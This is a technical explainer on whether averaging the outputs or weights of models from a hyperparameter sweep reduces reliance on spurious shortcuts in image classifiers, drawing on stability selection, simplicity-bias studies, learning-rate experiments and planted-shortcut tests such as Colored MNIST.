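### A confident run counts for more

So far each model has had equal influence on the average. Suppose that for the brown dog on grass, the fur model's scores for dog, cow and camel are three times as large, $(1.2,0,1.8)$ instead of $(0.4,0,0.6)$. The fur model still predicts "camel", but its average with the background model is now $(0.8,0.3,0.9)$, which wrongly predicts "camel" too.

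Lin and colleagues work out the effect in the example with ten features. They scale up both layers of one model so that its scores grow more than fivefold. For scores of $(2,1,1)$, a fivefold increase raises the probability that the model assigns to its top class from 58 per cent to 99. The averaged model's accuracy becomes

$$1-\frac{2q^3}{27}-\frac{5q^6}{243},$$

or 93.5 per cent at $q=0.9$, down from 97.3. It stays above a single model's 86.5 because the quieter model can still settle most of the ties. But the quieter model can't correct the cases in which all three of the confident model's cues indicate the same wrong class. Those account for the term $2q^3/27$, or 5.4 percentage points, and making the confident model more confident still has no further effect.

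The engineer has more reason to worry if the runs that use the shortcut are also more confident. Suppose the eight runs that use the background also produce scores twice as large, perhaps because they trained for longer. Each then outputs $2h+4g$, and the average over all twenty runs is $1.4h+1.6g$ instead of $h+0.8g$. A clear picture of a cow on a beach now scores $-0.2$, so the average mislabels a picture that most of the runs label correctly.

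### Neither rule can tell core features from shortcuts

In both accounts, a feature's weight after averaging depends only on how many runs learned it and how strongly they use it, not on whether it is spurious. The two-model example shows how much this matters. Each model still has two core features and three cues, and $q$ is 0.9, but the models may now share some features. Only the first row below is Lin and colleagues' own example, and the others follow from the same scoring rules.

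| Features the two models share | One model | Averaged outputs | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Both core features, no cues | 86.5% | 97.3% | 100% |
| All three cues, no core features | 86.5% | 86.5% | 67.6% |
| All features | 86.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% |

In the second row, both models have learned the two core features, and each has also learned three cues of its own. Weight averaging keeps the core features at full strength but cuts each cue to a quarter, so the six cues together are worth 1.5 points and can never outweigh the core features, which are worth 2. Output averaging cuts each cue only to a half, so the cues are worth 3 points and sometimes outweigh the core features.

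The difference between output averaging and weight averaging reconciles the two accounts. If each of $M$ runs learns its own cues, the number of cues grows with $M$. Output averaging divides each cue's weight by $M$, so their total influence stays constant, as Lin and colleagues' account implies. Weight averaging divides each cue's weight by $M^2$, so their total influence falls as $1/M$, and adding runs reduces it as the engineer hopes.

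The third row reverses the roles of the cues and the core features. Both models have learned the same three cues, but each has found core features that the other missed. Weight averaging keeps the cues at full weight and cuts these core features to a quarter of theirs. Accuracy falls from 86.5 per cent for a single model to 67.6 per cent for the averaged network.

Something like this could happen if the core feature is hard to learn. Suppose nine runs in ten learn the easy background feature, and three in ten learn to recognise a hoof, which identifies the animal when the rest of it is hidden. If the two features are equally strong in the runs that use them, averaging the outputs of many runs gives the background three times the hoof's weight, and averaging the model weights gives it nine times. The bottom row of the table shows the more familiar failure, in which all runs learn the same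 features and averaging changes nothing. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this failure, giving the example of reward models that all rely mainly on the length of a summary.

Experiments are needed to tell which row is closest to reality. Lin and colleagues conjecture that real networks share a larger fraction of their core features than of their spurious ones. They argue that there are many spurious features and each model learns only some of them, whereas there are few core features and fine-tuned models seem always to learn some of those. If the conjecture holds, averaging weights should beat averaging outputs. In one of their examples, two models each learn five core features and twenty spurious ones, and they share four of the core features but only one of the spurious ones. Their formulas then give 94.3 per cent accuracy for each model, 98.3 for averaged outputs and 99.2 for averaged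 weights.

They say they have no proof of the conjecture, and they tested it only indirectly. They combined CLIP, a general image model, with a copy fine-tuned on ImageNet. Averaging the two models' weights beat averaging their outputs on altered versions of ImageNet, where both models should have learned the core features of the classes. It did not beat averaging outputs on four datasets of places, cars, textures and food, where the fine-tuned copy should have learned few core features. This fits the conjecture, but nobody measured which features the two models shared. The two models also probably differ more than two runs from a hyperparameter sweep would, because only one of them was fine-tuned.

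### Requiring agreement instead of averaging

Statisticians have a stricter method that removes a variable if few of the fitted models select it, instead of only reducing its weight. They developed it for linear regression, where it is easy to see whether a model uses a variable.

The usual starting point is the *Lasso*, which fits a linear model with a penalty on the size of its coefficients:

$$\min_w\ \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-w\cdot x_i)^2+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|.$$

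The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and the Lasso *selects* the variables with nonzero coefficients. The regularization strength $\lambda$ is a hyperparameter, and a larger value usually means fewer selected variables.

Francis Bach's Bolasso procedure (*Bolasso*, 2008) runs the Lasso on $m$ bootstrap samples, each made by drawing $n$ examples at random, with replacement, from the original $n$. It keeps only the variables that the Lasso selects in every sample, then refits the model on those variables without the penalty.

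This works because the Lasso's mistakes are asymmetric. *Model-Consistent Sparse Estimation through the Bootstrap* (Bach, 2009) shows that if the penalty shrinks at a particular rate as the data grow, the Lasso selects all the relevant variables with probability tending to one, but also selects irrelevant ones with a probability that stays above zero. Intersecting the selections from many fits removes the irrelevant ones. If a relevant variable had a 99.9 per cent chance of selection in each of ten independent fits and an irrelevant one had a 50 per cent chance, the relevant one would survive all ten about 99 per cent of the time and the irrelevant one about 0.1 per cent. Bootstrap samples overlap, so the fits aren't independent, but Bach proves that the intersection still recovers the correct set with enough data and enough bootstrap samples.

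Strict intersection discards a variable if even one run misses it. If nineteen of the engineer's twenty runs had learned the shape, strict intersection would still drop it, while weight averaging in the simplified model would keep $0.95^2$, or about 90 per cent, of its weight. *Stability selection* tolerates some misses. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, run a selection method such as the Lasso on many random subsamples, usually half the data each, and keep the variables selected more often than a set threshold. *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) describes the Bolasso as a version of this method that uses bootstrap samples and requires every run to select a variable.

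Stability selection also uses a range of regularization strengths, much like a hyperparameter sweep. According to *High-dimensional regression in practice* (2018), a variable passes if its selection frequency exceeds the threshold at *any* strength in the range. Requiring it to pass at every strength would be a poor test, because a large enough penalty removes all the variables, including the relevant ones.

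### What the error bound covers

Stability selection comes with a guarantee. Let $D$ be the number of candidate variables, $k$ the number that the method selects on each subsample, $\pi$ the threshold, which must be above one half, and $V$ the number of irrelevant variables that end up in the final set. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[V]\ \le\ \frac{k^2}{(2\pi-1)\,D}.$$

With 1,000 candidates, 20 selected per subsample and a threshold of 0.9, the expected number of false selections is at most $400/(0.8\times1000)=0.5$. A smaller $k$ tightens the bound, but *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) advises choosing $k$ large enough to include all the relevant variables.

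The proof multiplies probabilities in the same way as the result for weight averaging. We split the data at random into two halves. If the method selects an irrelevant variable on one half with probability at most $k/D$, it selects that variable on both halves with probability at most $(k/D)^2$, because the halves are independent draws. If the method selects a variable on a fraction $\pi$ of all halves, it must select that variable on both halves in at least a fraction $2\pi-1$ of the splits. An irrelevant variable meets this condition with probability at most $(k/D)^2/(2\pi-1)$, and summing over at most $D$ irrelevant variables gives the bound.

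*Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates* (2014) states the two assumptions needed to limit each irrelevant variable to $k/D$. All irrelevant variables must have the same chance of selection, and the method must be better than random guessing at picking relevant ones. Shah and Samworth removed both assumptions in *Variable selection with error control* (2011). They argue that precisely defining "signal" and "noise" variables doesn't help, and they instead bound the number of selected variables that have a low selection probability under the underlying method.

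Their wording shows why the guarantee doesn't cover the engineer's problem. A chance correlation, such as one between the animal and the last digit of the photograph's file name, is weak and depends on which photographs happen to be in the sample. It appears in only some halves of the data, so its selection probability is low. But if 98 per cent of 10,000 photographs show the usual background, such as grass behind cows, the proportion will be about the same in almost any random half. The background also helps to predict the label when the animal is hard to see, so the Lasso will select it on nearly every half. The probability of selection on both halves is then close to one, so squaring doesn't filter out the background.

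The Bolasso would be correct by its own standard if it kept the background. It recovers the variables that belong in the best linear model of the population the data came from, and the background belongs in that model if the cows are on pastures and the camels are in deserts. Resampling imitates collecting more photographs of the same kind, so it provides no information about cows on beaches.

A hyperparameter sweep protects less than resampling does, even against chance correlations, because all the engineer's runs train on the same photographs. To get the same protection, she would have to train each run on a different random subset of them.

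## Measurements: does changing hyperparameters change which features a model learns?

Whether averaging weakens a shortcut depends on how many runs learn it, and the engineer's figure of eight in twenty has so far been an assumption. To measure how much real training runs differ, some researchers compared the mistakes that models make on ordinary test images, while others planted a shortcut and checked how heavily each model relied on it.

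### Differences on ordinary test images

In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) trained or collected 82 image classifiers and compared them with one base model. The base model was a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, which labelled about 76 per cent of ImageNet test images correctly. Some of the other models differed from it only in their random starting weights, while others differed in hyperparameters, architecture, training objective or training data. The measure for each pair was *error inconsistency*, the share of test images that exactly one of the two models labels correctly.

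They also tested how much the models' internal features overlap. Just before giving its answer, a network computes a list of numbers that describes the image. They joined the lists from two models and ranked the entries with a rule meant to favour diverse ones. They then fitted a linear classifier to the top 256 entries, then the top 512, and so on, until the classifier reached 76 per cent accuracy. The classifier needs more entries if the two models describe images similarly.

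| What differs from the base model | Error inconsistency | Combined features needed for 76% accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights only | 8.5% | 2,304 |
| Hyperparameters | 8.5–11.3% | 2,057 |
| Architecture | 10.3–14.7% | 1,392 |
| Training data | 12.5–23.0% | 512 |

By both measures, new hyperparameters changed the model only slightly more than a new seed did. Changing the learning rate to 0.05 or 0.2 raised error inconsistency from 8.5 to at most 8.9 per cent. A dropout rate of 0.7 raised it to 10.6 per cent, but that model was also less accurate, and a less accurate model makes extra mistakes that the other model doesn't. The most different model, ALIGN, reached 23 per cent, still well below the 37 per cent we would expect if two models of this accuracy made mistakes independently.

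These figures may understate how much a wide hyperparameter sweep can change what models learn. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues kept only models with 74 to 78 per cent accuracy in their main comparison, so that differences in behaviour would not just reflect differences in accuracy. This excluded 25 of their 51 hyperparameter variants, including the runs that changed only the learning rate, to 0.01 or 1.0.

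Ordinary test images are also a poor way to detect shortcuts. In the earlier test set of 1,000 photographs, a model that used only shape and a model that used only the background would disagree on just the 20 animals that stand on the wrong background. These two models use entirely different features, yet their error inconsistency would be 2 per cent, lower than that of two ImageNet models that differ only in their seeds.

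### Equal scores, different shortcuts

To tell two such models apart, the engineer needs images on which the shortcut fails. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call evaluations of this kind *stress tests*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that score about equally well on in-distribution data. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, they varied choices that should not matter, such as the random seed. Performance stayed about the same in-distribution but varied from run to run on the stress tests. They report that even models whose training differs only in the seed can learn different shortcuts. The BERT copies that Juneja and colleagues sorted into two clusters are an example from language.

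D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from what they call a *structural* failure. In one example, a classifier for skin lesions relied on ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the image does not show, so the best possible model for in-distribution data has to use the ink. Retraining with another seed is unlikely to help, because using the ink improves in-distribution accuracy whatever the seed. The error on the photograph in which a tree hides the animal is also structural, and averaging many well-fitted runs did not remove it.

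Averaging is more likely to remove a spurious correlation when the core feature alone is enough to predict the label. A run can then score well with or without the shortcut, so some runs may rely on it while others don't. The data allow this variation, but whether it occurs depends on how the network learns.

### Why identical networks can learn different features

*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) explains how a seed can determine which features a network learns. A classifier can recognise a car by its wheels or by its headlights, and most photographs of cars show both. In the paper's simplified case, each class has two such features. 80 per cent of the class's examples contain both features, 10 per cent contain only the first, and 10 per cent contain only the second.

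The network quickly learns one feature for each class, which is enough to classify 90 per cent of the training examples correctly. Once it classifies an example correctly by a wide margin, that example has almost no further effect on the weights. The remaining 10 per cent are too few for the network to learn the other feature, so it memorises them using the noise in them. It reaches 100 per cent accuracy on the training examples and 90 per cent on new ones.

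The random starting weights determine which of the two features a network learns for a given class, with even odds. The chance that ten runs all learn the same one is 1 in 512, so their averaged output almost certainly uses both. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for two-layer convolutional networks. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, ten 34-layer networks averaged 71.7 per cent accuracy individually, and averaging their outputs gave 76.9 per cent. Training the sum of ten networks as one large model gave 68.9 per cent, so the gain did not come from size.

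The features that vary between runs here are *core* features. Wheels and headlights are both real parts of a car, and averaging helps because it combines them. Discarding every feature that only half the runs learned would remove both.

The argument also depends on the two features being equally easy to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li contrast their case with earlier work in which one feature lets the network memorise and the other lets it generalise. In that work, the learning rate, not the seed, determines which feature the network learns. Grass is probably easier to learn than the shape of a cow, so the engineer's problem looks more like this unequal case.

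### When every run takes the same shortcut

Experiments with very unequal features show little variation between runs. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) call one feature simpler than another if its decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of trained networks to use the simplest predictive feature and neglect the others.

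In one experiment, each image joined a handwritten digit, zero or one, to a photograph of a car or a truck. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half of the image predicted the label. Four kinds of network, including a ResNet-50, learned to use only the digit, and randomising the photographs left their accuracy essentially unchanged. Yet one of the four reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Averaging didn't solve the problem either, as ensembles of independently trained models still ignored all the more complex features on the study's datasets.

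In another experiment, they made the simple feature predict the label only 95 per cent of the time, while each complex feature predicted it perfectly. They searched over learning rate, batch size (the number of examples per training step), momentum (how far each step continues the previous ones) and weight decay, and selected models by validation accuracy. Every selected model still relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95 per cent. A model that had fully learned a complex feature would have scored higher on the validation data and been selected, so probably none of the settings they tried produced one.

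Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, conclude from this work that varying the architecture, hyperparameters or random seed has "no effect on the simplicity bias". Their own experiment used collages of four small images, one each from sets of handwritten digits, house numbers, clothes and everyday objects. All four images predicted the label in training. For each test set, they randomised three of the four, so a model could score above 50 per cent only by using the remaining one.

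They trained 32 small networks that differed only in their seeds, and repeated this five times. Every network used the handwritten digit and nothing else. The best of the 32 scored 99.7 per cent when the digit was informative, but 50.0, 51.2 and 50.1 on the house numbers, clothes and objects. The same kind of network could reach 89.7, 77.4 and 68.7 per cent on these when it had no alternative. (A penalty that pushed the models to differ did produce some that used the other images.)

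If real shortcuts behave like the handwritten digit, the models will share them and averaging will preserve them. The network relies on the digit in every run, although any of the four images would be enough for the task. So runs can all learn the same feature even when a dataset permits many solutions.

The collages are limited evidence about hyperparameters, however, because all 32 networks had the same settings. The claim that settings don't matter rests mainly on Shah and colleagues. Teney and colleagues also tried dropout, which had a small effect: at the best rate, the top scores on the other three images rose to 54.8, 52.9 and 54.9 per cent.

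### Learning rate and reliance on the shortcut

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, by Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, varies the learning rate. In most of their experiments, they trained each network at a constant learning rate until it classified every training example correctly, and averaged the results over at least three seeds. They tested increasingly high rates until training failed or accuracy fell sharply.

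Their datasets pair an easy shortcut with a harder core feature. In Colored MNIST, the shortcut is again the digit's colour. Double MNIST shows two digits side by side, and the brighter one is the shortcut. MNIST-CIFAR extends the joined images of Shah and colleagues to ten classes. Unlike the earlier digit-and-photograph images, these training sets contain exceptions, in which the shortcut points to the wrong label. The exceptions make up 2.5 per cent of Colored MNIST and Double MNIST, and 10 per cent of MNIST-CIFAR for most networks. In the test images, the shortcut is unrelated to the label.

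The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy across learning rates. Higher rates generally did better.

| Dataset | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Colored MNIST | Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet-50 | 23.3% | 34.4% |
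| MNIST-CIFAR | Fully connected | 35.2% | 35.4% |

The networks with small learning rates also reached 100 per cent accuracy in training, and further training barely changed the test results, which suggests that they had not simply learned less. Because accuracy measures reliance on a feature only indirectly, Barsbey and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the image contributed to the prediction. On Double MNIST, where the two digits occupy different parts of the image, networks with larger learning rates relied more on the core digit.

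Their explanation starts from the observation that networks learn the easy shortcut early at any learning rate, and at that stage they misclassify the exceptions to it. A large learning rate makes the network's scores grow quickly, so it becomes very confident, even about the exceptions it gets wrong. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the exceptions begin to dominate training.

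In a batch of 100 examples with ten exceptions, a two-class model that always follows the shortcut gets those ten wrong. If its score for the chosen class exceeds the other by 1, the exceptions account for 32 per cent of the total loss. If the gap grows to 5, they account for 99 per cent, though the model's answers haven't changed. The resulting large updates disrupt the parts of the network that use the shortcut. A small learning rate causes less of this disruption, and the network can keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions.

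Across their runs, accuracy on the test images correlated strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from the exceptions. This fits the explanation, but the correlation doesn't show that the exceptions caused the improvement.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Changing hyperparameters does not change which features a model learns on the collages. Every training image fits the shortcut, so there are no exceptions to produce a large loss at any learning rate. The original digit-and-photograph images also have no exceptions, and a ResNet-50 trained on them ignored the photographs. In the version with exceptions, its accuracy depended on the learning rate. The two experiments also differ in the number of classes and other details, so a cleaner test would hold everything else fixed and raise the share of exceptions from zero.

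A theoretical result also suggests that exceptions matter. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a two-layer network on a task where the label depends on whether two inputs match (the core feature) and a third input is the shortcut. They prove that if exceptions to the shortcut become rare enough as the number of inputs grows, the network learns the shortcut and gets nearly every exception wrong. This holds across a wide range of learning rates, network widths and starting weight scales. But the theorem requires the learning rate to shrink as inputs are added, so it doesn't rule out that the largest usable learning rates change what the network learns.

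Preliminary evidence suggests that if exceptions keep a constant share of the data, the network eventually learns the core feature too. It also keeps the shortcut, and the two features end up in separate parts of the network. A run can therefore handle most exceptions correctly and still respond to the shortcut.

The grid search by Shah and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the learning-rate results, because its data did contain exceptions. In 10 per cent of the examples, the simple feature was close to zero and carried no information, so a model that followed it got about half of these wrong, yet no setting helped. One possible reason is that a feature close to zero produces a score close to zero, so the network's mistakes were never very confident. The type of network may also matter, since the grid search used fully connected networks, which also responded little to the learning rate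 on Colored MNIST and MNIST-CIFAR. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Barsbey and colleagues raised a fully connected network's accuracy from 55.3 to 85.7 per cent on a synthetic task about odd and even counts.

The statement by Teney and colleagues is therefore too broad. It fits data where the spurious correlation has no exceptions, and some data where it has them, but on other data the learning rate makes a large difference. About 2 per cent of the engineer's photographs show an animal on the wrong background, close to the 2.5 per cent of exceptions in Colored MNIST, so she has reason to expect her settings to matter.

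### Choosing a setting instead of averaging over all of them

If the learning rate has a consistent effect, the differences between the engineer's runs are not just luck, and she can use them to choose which runs to keep. Including runs at small learning rates would make the average rely more on the shortcut, so she may do better to average only the runs at large learning rates, if she averages at all. She can also follow the rule "use the largest learning rate that trains well" without any photographs of cows on beaches.

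Other hyperparameters can have similar effects. With a ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST, accuracy ranged from 68.4 to 90.3 per cent across batch sizes and from 68.4 to 91.2 per cent across momentum values. With L2 regularization, which works much like weight decay, it ranged from 71.7 to 89.7 per cent. Combining L2 regularization with a large learning rate gave 92.2 to 94.3 per cent, which was better than using a large learning rate alone.

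Weight decay is not a dependable remedy, though. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) tests it together with training methods that use masks to identify the irrelevant parts of an image. On one dataset with a planted decoy, how little the model relied on the decoy was closely tied to weight decay when some masks were available. Without any masks, accuracy collapsed at every value of weight decay.

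Most of the large learning-rate effects also come from networks trained from scratch, whereas weight averaging normally needs models that start from the same pretrained weights. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour and gender are correlated. Worst-group accuracy ranged only from 40.9 to 48.2 per cent across learning rates that differed by a factor of a thousand. Wortsman and colleagues found barriers between fine-tuned models mainly at high learning rates. The settings most likely to suppress the shortcut may therefore produce the models that are hardest to combine by averaging weights, and the engineer might have to average outputs instead.

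## Experiments with planted shortcuts in image classifiers

A researcher who plants a shortcut in the training images knows what it is and can break it at test time. Several groups have done this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then averaged the trained models. In most of these experiments, the models differed only in their random seeds.

### Digits on photographic backgrounds

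The most detailed of these experiments is in Hidayat's bachelor's thesis at TU Delft. In training, each of the ten digits appears only on its own set of $N$ photographs from CIFAR-10, so the photograph alone is enough to identify the label. The shortcut gets harder to learn as $N$ grows, because the network has to recognise ten photographs at $N=1$ and 640 at $N=64$.

Hidayat trained LeNets, small convolutional networks with about 62,000 parameters, with the same hyperparameters but different seeds, and averaged the probabilities from up to eight of them. The main test reshuffled the backgrounds, so that a 3 might appear on a photograph that had appeared behind 7s in training. Each result is a mean over 20 repetitions.

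Averaging helped most at $N=8$, where accuracy on the reshuffled images rose from 71.3 per cent for one model to 88.4 per cent for eight. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this gain runs from 8.4 to 26.8 points. At $N=4$, accuracy rose only from 37.5 to 42.1 per cent. At the lowest values of $N$, nearly all predictions followed the background, even after averaging eight models. At $N=32$ and above, a single model already scored more than 91 per cent, so averaging could add little. The digit was learnable throughout, since a LeNet trained on digits without backgrounds reached about 94 per cent.

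At $N=8$, the share of predictions that matched the background's old digit fell from 26.9 to 16.3 per cent. The 16.3 per cent overstates how often the background misled the average, because some of those predictions were correct. Accuracy was 88.4 per cent, and the two figures add up to 104.7 per cent, so the background's old digit must have been the right answer on at least 4.7 per cent of the test images. If the backgrounds were reshuffled at random among the ten digits, the old digit would be right about 10 per cent of the time, and a model that ignored the background would still score about 10 per cent on this measure. The excess over that level would then have fallen from about 17 points to about 6.

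The eight models probably differed in how much they used the background. Hidayat drew random subsets of two or four models from each group of eight and compared their accuracy. The choice of subset mattered most at intermediate $N$, where averaging also helped most. Most of the gain at $N=8$ came from adding the second model. When two models disagree, there is no majority, so the correct prediction was probably the more confident one in most disagreements. In the earlier example, by contrast, the engineer's background models were more confident and made the average worse.

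### Why unfamiliar backgrounds are easier

A second test used background photographs that no model had seen. At $N=4$, averaging eight models raised accuracy on these images from 45.7 to 67.6 per cent, compared with a gain of less than five points for the same models on the reshuffled images.

A likely reason is that reshuffled backgrounds push every model that uses them towards the same wrong digit, while unseen backgrounds push them towards different ones. Suppose three of eight models use the digit, five use the background, and all are fully confident. For a 3 on a photograph that used to accompany 7s, the average gives "7" a probability of five eighths and "3" three eighths. On an unseen photograph, the five background models have no familiar background to use. If no more than two of them predict the same wrong digit, "3" wins with three eighths. The five models depend on the background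 just as much in both cases, but averaging cancels their errors only on the unseen photograph.

A test set of unusual backgrounds could therefore make averaging look better to the engineer than it is. Her eight background models might each misclassify a cow on a lunar landscape differently, so averaging could cancel some of their errors, but all eight would label a cow on sand "camel", and averaging would not correct an error they all share.

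### A different loss and a larger network

Hidayat's main results use mean squared error as the training loss, and averaging eight models ($N=8$) raised accuracy by 17 points. That gain disappeared when only the loss was changed to cross-entropy. The reported differences between the two losses imply that accuracy with cross-entropy was about 38 per cent for one model and 37 per cent for eight. The largest gain from averaging with cross-entropy was 5.3 points, at $N=16$, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.9.

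Hidayat also trained two larger residual networks, with about 175,000 and 369,000 parameters. At $N=8$, the smaller one scored 13.0 per cent on reshuffled images and the larger one 26.6 per cent, both far below the LeNet's 71.3 per cent. Hidayat suggests that a network with more capacity can memorise more backgrounds and so keeps using the shortcut at higher $N$, but treats this as evidence about one benchmark only.

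Averaging two of the smaller residual networks gained at most 2.5 points, which was within the margin of error. At $N=16$, the single larger network beat the pair by 25.4 points, although it had only slightly more parameters than the two together. The interval is wide, from 7.4 to 42.5 points, and Hidayat excluded results with in-distribution accuracy below 90 per cent, which removed 6 of 20 results for the smaller network and 1 of 10 for the larger. Even so, averaging two models may not be the best use of a fixed number of parameters.

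For the LeNets trained with each loss and for the smaller residual network, the gain from averaging on reshuffled images peaked at the lowest $N$ for which a single model was right more than half the time. We would expect this if averaging mostly favours whichever feature already decides most predictions, since it would then help when that feature is the digit but have little effect, or even hurt, when it is the background.

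### Thirty-two shortcuts or one

Hidayat's images contain one shortcut, and models differ in how much they use it. Lin and colleagues built MultiColorMNIST, a dataset in which models can also differ in *which* shortcuts they use. Each image contains a digit and 32 coloured patches. In training, the label determines the colour of every patch. For example, the first patch might always be white and the second always yellow when the digit is a 5. At test time, each patch takes a random colour with probability $q$, so a larger $q$ means a larger shift.

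The trained networks were small, had two layers, and differed only in their starting weights. At $q=0.7$, two networks scored 71.05 and 71.77 per cent, and their averaged outputs scored 78.64 per cent. In a companion dataset, SingleColorMNIST, all 32 patches have the same colour, so there is only one shortcut. The table gives accuracy as the number of averaged models grows.

| Models averaged | 32 shortcuts, $q=0.7$ | 32 shortcuts, $q=0.9$ | One shortcut, $q=0.7$ | One shortcut, $q=0.9$ |
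|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7% | 26.7% | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| 2 | 78.9% | 29.9% | 37.3% | 19.2% |
| 4 | 84.4% | 32.7% | 37.4% | 19.2% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 34.5% | 37.4% | 19.2% |

Every network with one shortcut had learned to use the colour and hardly anything else, so averaging sixteen of them was no better than using one. At $q=0.7$ the colour is still right for 30 per cent of images, and a random colour is right by chance for a tenth of the other 70 per cent, so a model that used only the colour would score 37 per cent. At $q=0.9$ it would score 19 per cent. The measured accuracies are almost exactly the same as these figures.

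With 32 shortcuts, averaging worked because each network had learned a different subset of the patches. Lin and colleagues checked this by blacking out one patch at a time and measuring how much the prediction changed. Each network responded to some patches and barely to others, while the average responded to more of them.

The average therefore used *more* shortcuts than its members did, as the paper's theory predicts. A model can also score higher on this test without using the digit at all. At $q=0.7$, each patch indicates the right label 37 per cent of the time and any particular wrong label 7 per cent of the time. A model that ignored the digit and gave all 32 patches equal weight would get roughly 98 per cent of images right. The rise from 71.7 to 86.8 per cent could come entirely from combining more patches, so it offers little guidance to an engineer who wants a model to ignore them.

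Shah and colleagues found that their ensembles ignored the more complex features, but that averaging did help on synthetic data where several features were equally simple. In these experiments, averaging helped when runs differed in whether they used a shortcut or in which one they used, and did almost nothing when all runs used the same easy shortcut.

### A colour that predicts better than the digit

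*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* includes a test on ColoredMNIST, where colour predicts the training label better than the digit's shape does. Arjovsky and colleagues designed the dataset, which has two classes, low digits and high digits. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape predicts the label only 75 per cent of the time. Colour predicts it 80 per cent of the time in one part of the data and 90 per cent in another. In a third part, the relation is reversed, and colour predicts the label only 10 per cent of the time.

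When colour and shape disagree in the first two parts, colour is more likely to be right. The most accurate rule for the training data is thus to follow the colour every time, and that rule scores 10 per cent on the third part. The experiment came out almost exactly there:

| Method | Accuracy with reversed colours |
|---|---|
| One model | 10.3% |
| 20 models, averaged outputs | 9.9% |
| 20 models, averaged weights | 10.6% |
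| 60 models, averaged weights | 10.3% |

Averaging the models' outputs also failed, so incompatible weights were not the only problem. All the runs had learned the colour shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of failure structural.

In a second version of the test, the researchers selected models by their accuracy on the reversed colours, which an engineer normally couldn't do. The selected single model scored 21.5 per cent, while the averages of all 20 models stayed at about 10 per cent. So training produced some models that relied on colour a little less, but averaging them with the others removed that advantage. A variant of weight averaging that kept only models that improved the average also scored 21.5 per cent.

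Two invariance methods, Arjovsky and colleagues' IRM and the later Fishr, reached 58.5 and 58.9 per cent with the same kind of selection. Both also fell to about 10 per cent when the researchers could choose models only by accuracy on data like the training data, so even methods designed to handle such shifts depended on information about the reversed colours.

This is also the only experiment here that averaged runs with different hyperparameters. The hyperparameters came from DiWA's usual mild ranges, with learning rates that varied by at most a factor of five. A wider range might have included runs that relied less on the colour, but any run that did so consistently would have scored worse on the training distribution.

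### Models can disagree and still share a shortcut

Checking whether models disagree is an unreliable way to detect a shortcut they share. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) show why with an experiment in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*. They sorted the digits 1 to 9 into three classes and coloured some of the training images red, green or blue according to class. They trained small networks with different seeds, averaged them in groups of three, and tested the averages on images without colour.

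| Share of training images with the colour cue | Accuracy without colour |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 95% | 67% |
| 100% | 41% |

Guessing among three classes gives about 33 per cent accuracy, so networks trained with a perfect colour cue had learned little about shape. When half of the training images lacked the cue, the networks had to learn shape to classify them, and accuracy barely fell. Leaving the cue out of even 5 per cent of the images, about 500 of the 10,000, made a large difference. These exceptions lack the cue, while in the engineer's cows on sand the cue is present but wrong, but both kinds push the network towards the core feature.

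A much smaller cue, a single coloured pixel in the corner, also reduced accuracy. It fell to about 68 per cent when every training image had the pixel, though the three repetitions varied widely. Wimmer and colleagues do not report the accuracy of single networks, so we can't tell how much averaging helped. But averaging three networks did not eliminate the harm from either cue when it was in every training image.

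Wimmer and colleagues mainly studied how the networks disagree. They showed the networks handwritten zeros, which were not among the training classes. Networks trained with the perfect colour cue were almost fully confident, yet often chose different classes for the same zero. Networks trained without a cue showed a wider mix of confidence and disagreement. Wimmer and colleagues take this as evidence that shortcuts lead models to learn conflicting hypotheses.

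However, disagreement on these images does not show that the networks learned different features. All three may have relied on colour. The training data did not determine how they should classify a black-and-white zero, so their random seeds could have determined the answer. If the zeros had been red, all three networks would probably have chosen the class that was red in training. Wimmer and colleagues note that shortcut learning can occur without conflict if all the models learn the same shortcut.

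The engineer's models that rely on the background might likewise disagree about a cow in a white studio but give the same wrong answer for a cow on a beach. To test whether they share the shortcut, she has to keep the backgrounds and change which animal appears with each one, as Hidayat did.

### Varying hyperparameters instead of seeds

None of these experiments fully tests the engineer's plan. There seems to be no published image experiment that trains models over a wide range of hyperparameters, averages them and measures how much the average relies on a planted shortcut. Hidayat, Lin and colleagues, and Wimmer and colleagues averaged models trained with different seeds. The ColoredMNIST test varied hyperparameters only mildly, and used data where the shortcut predicts the label better than the core feature does.

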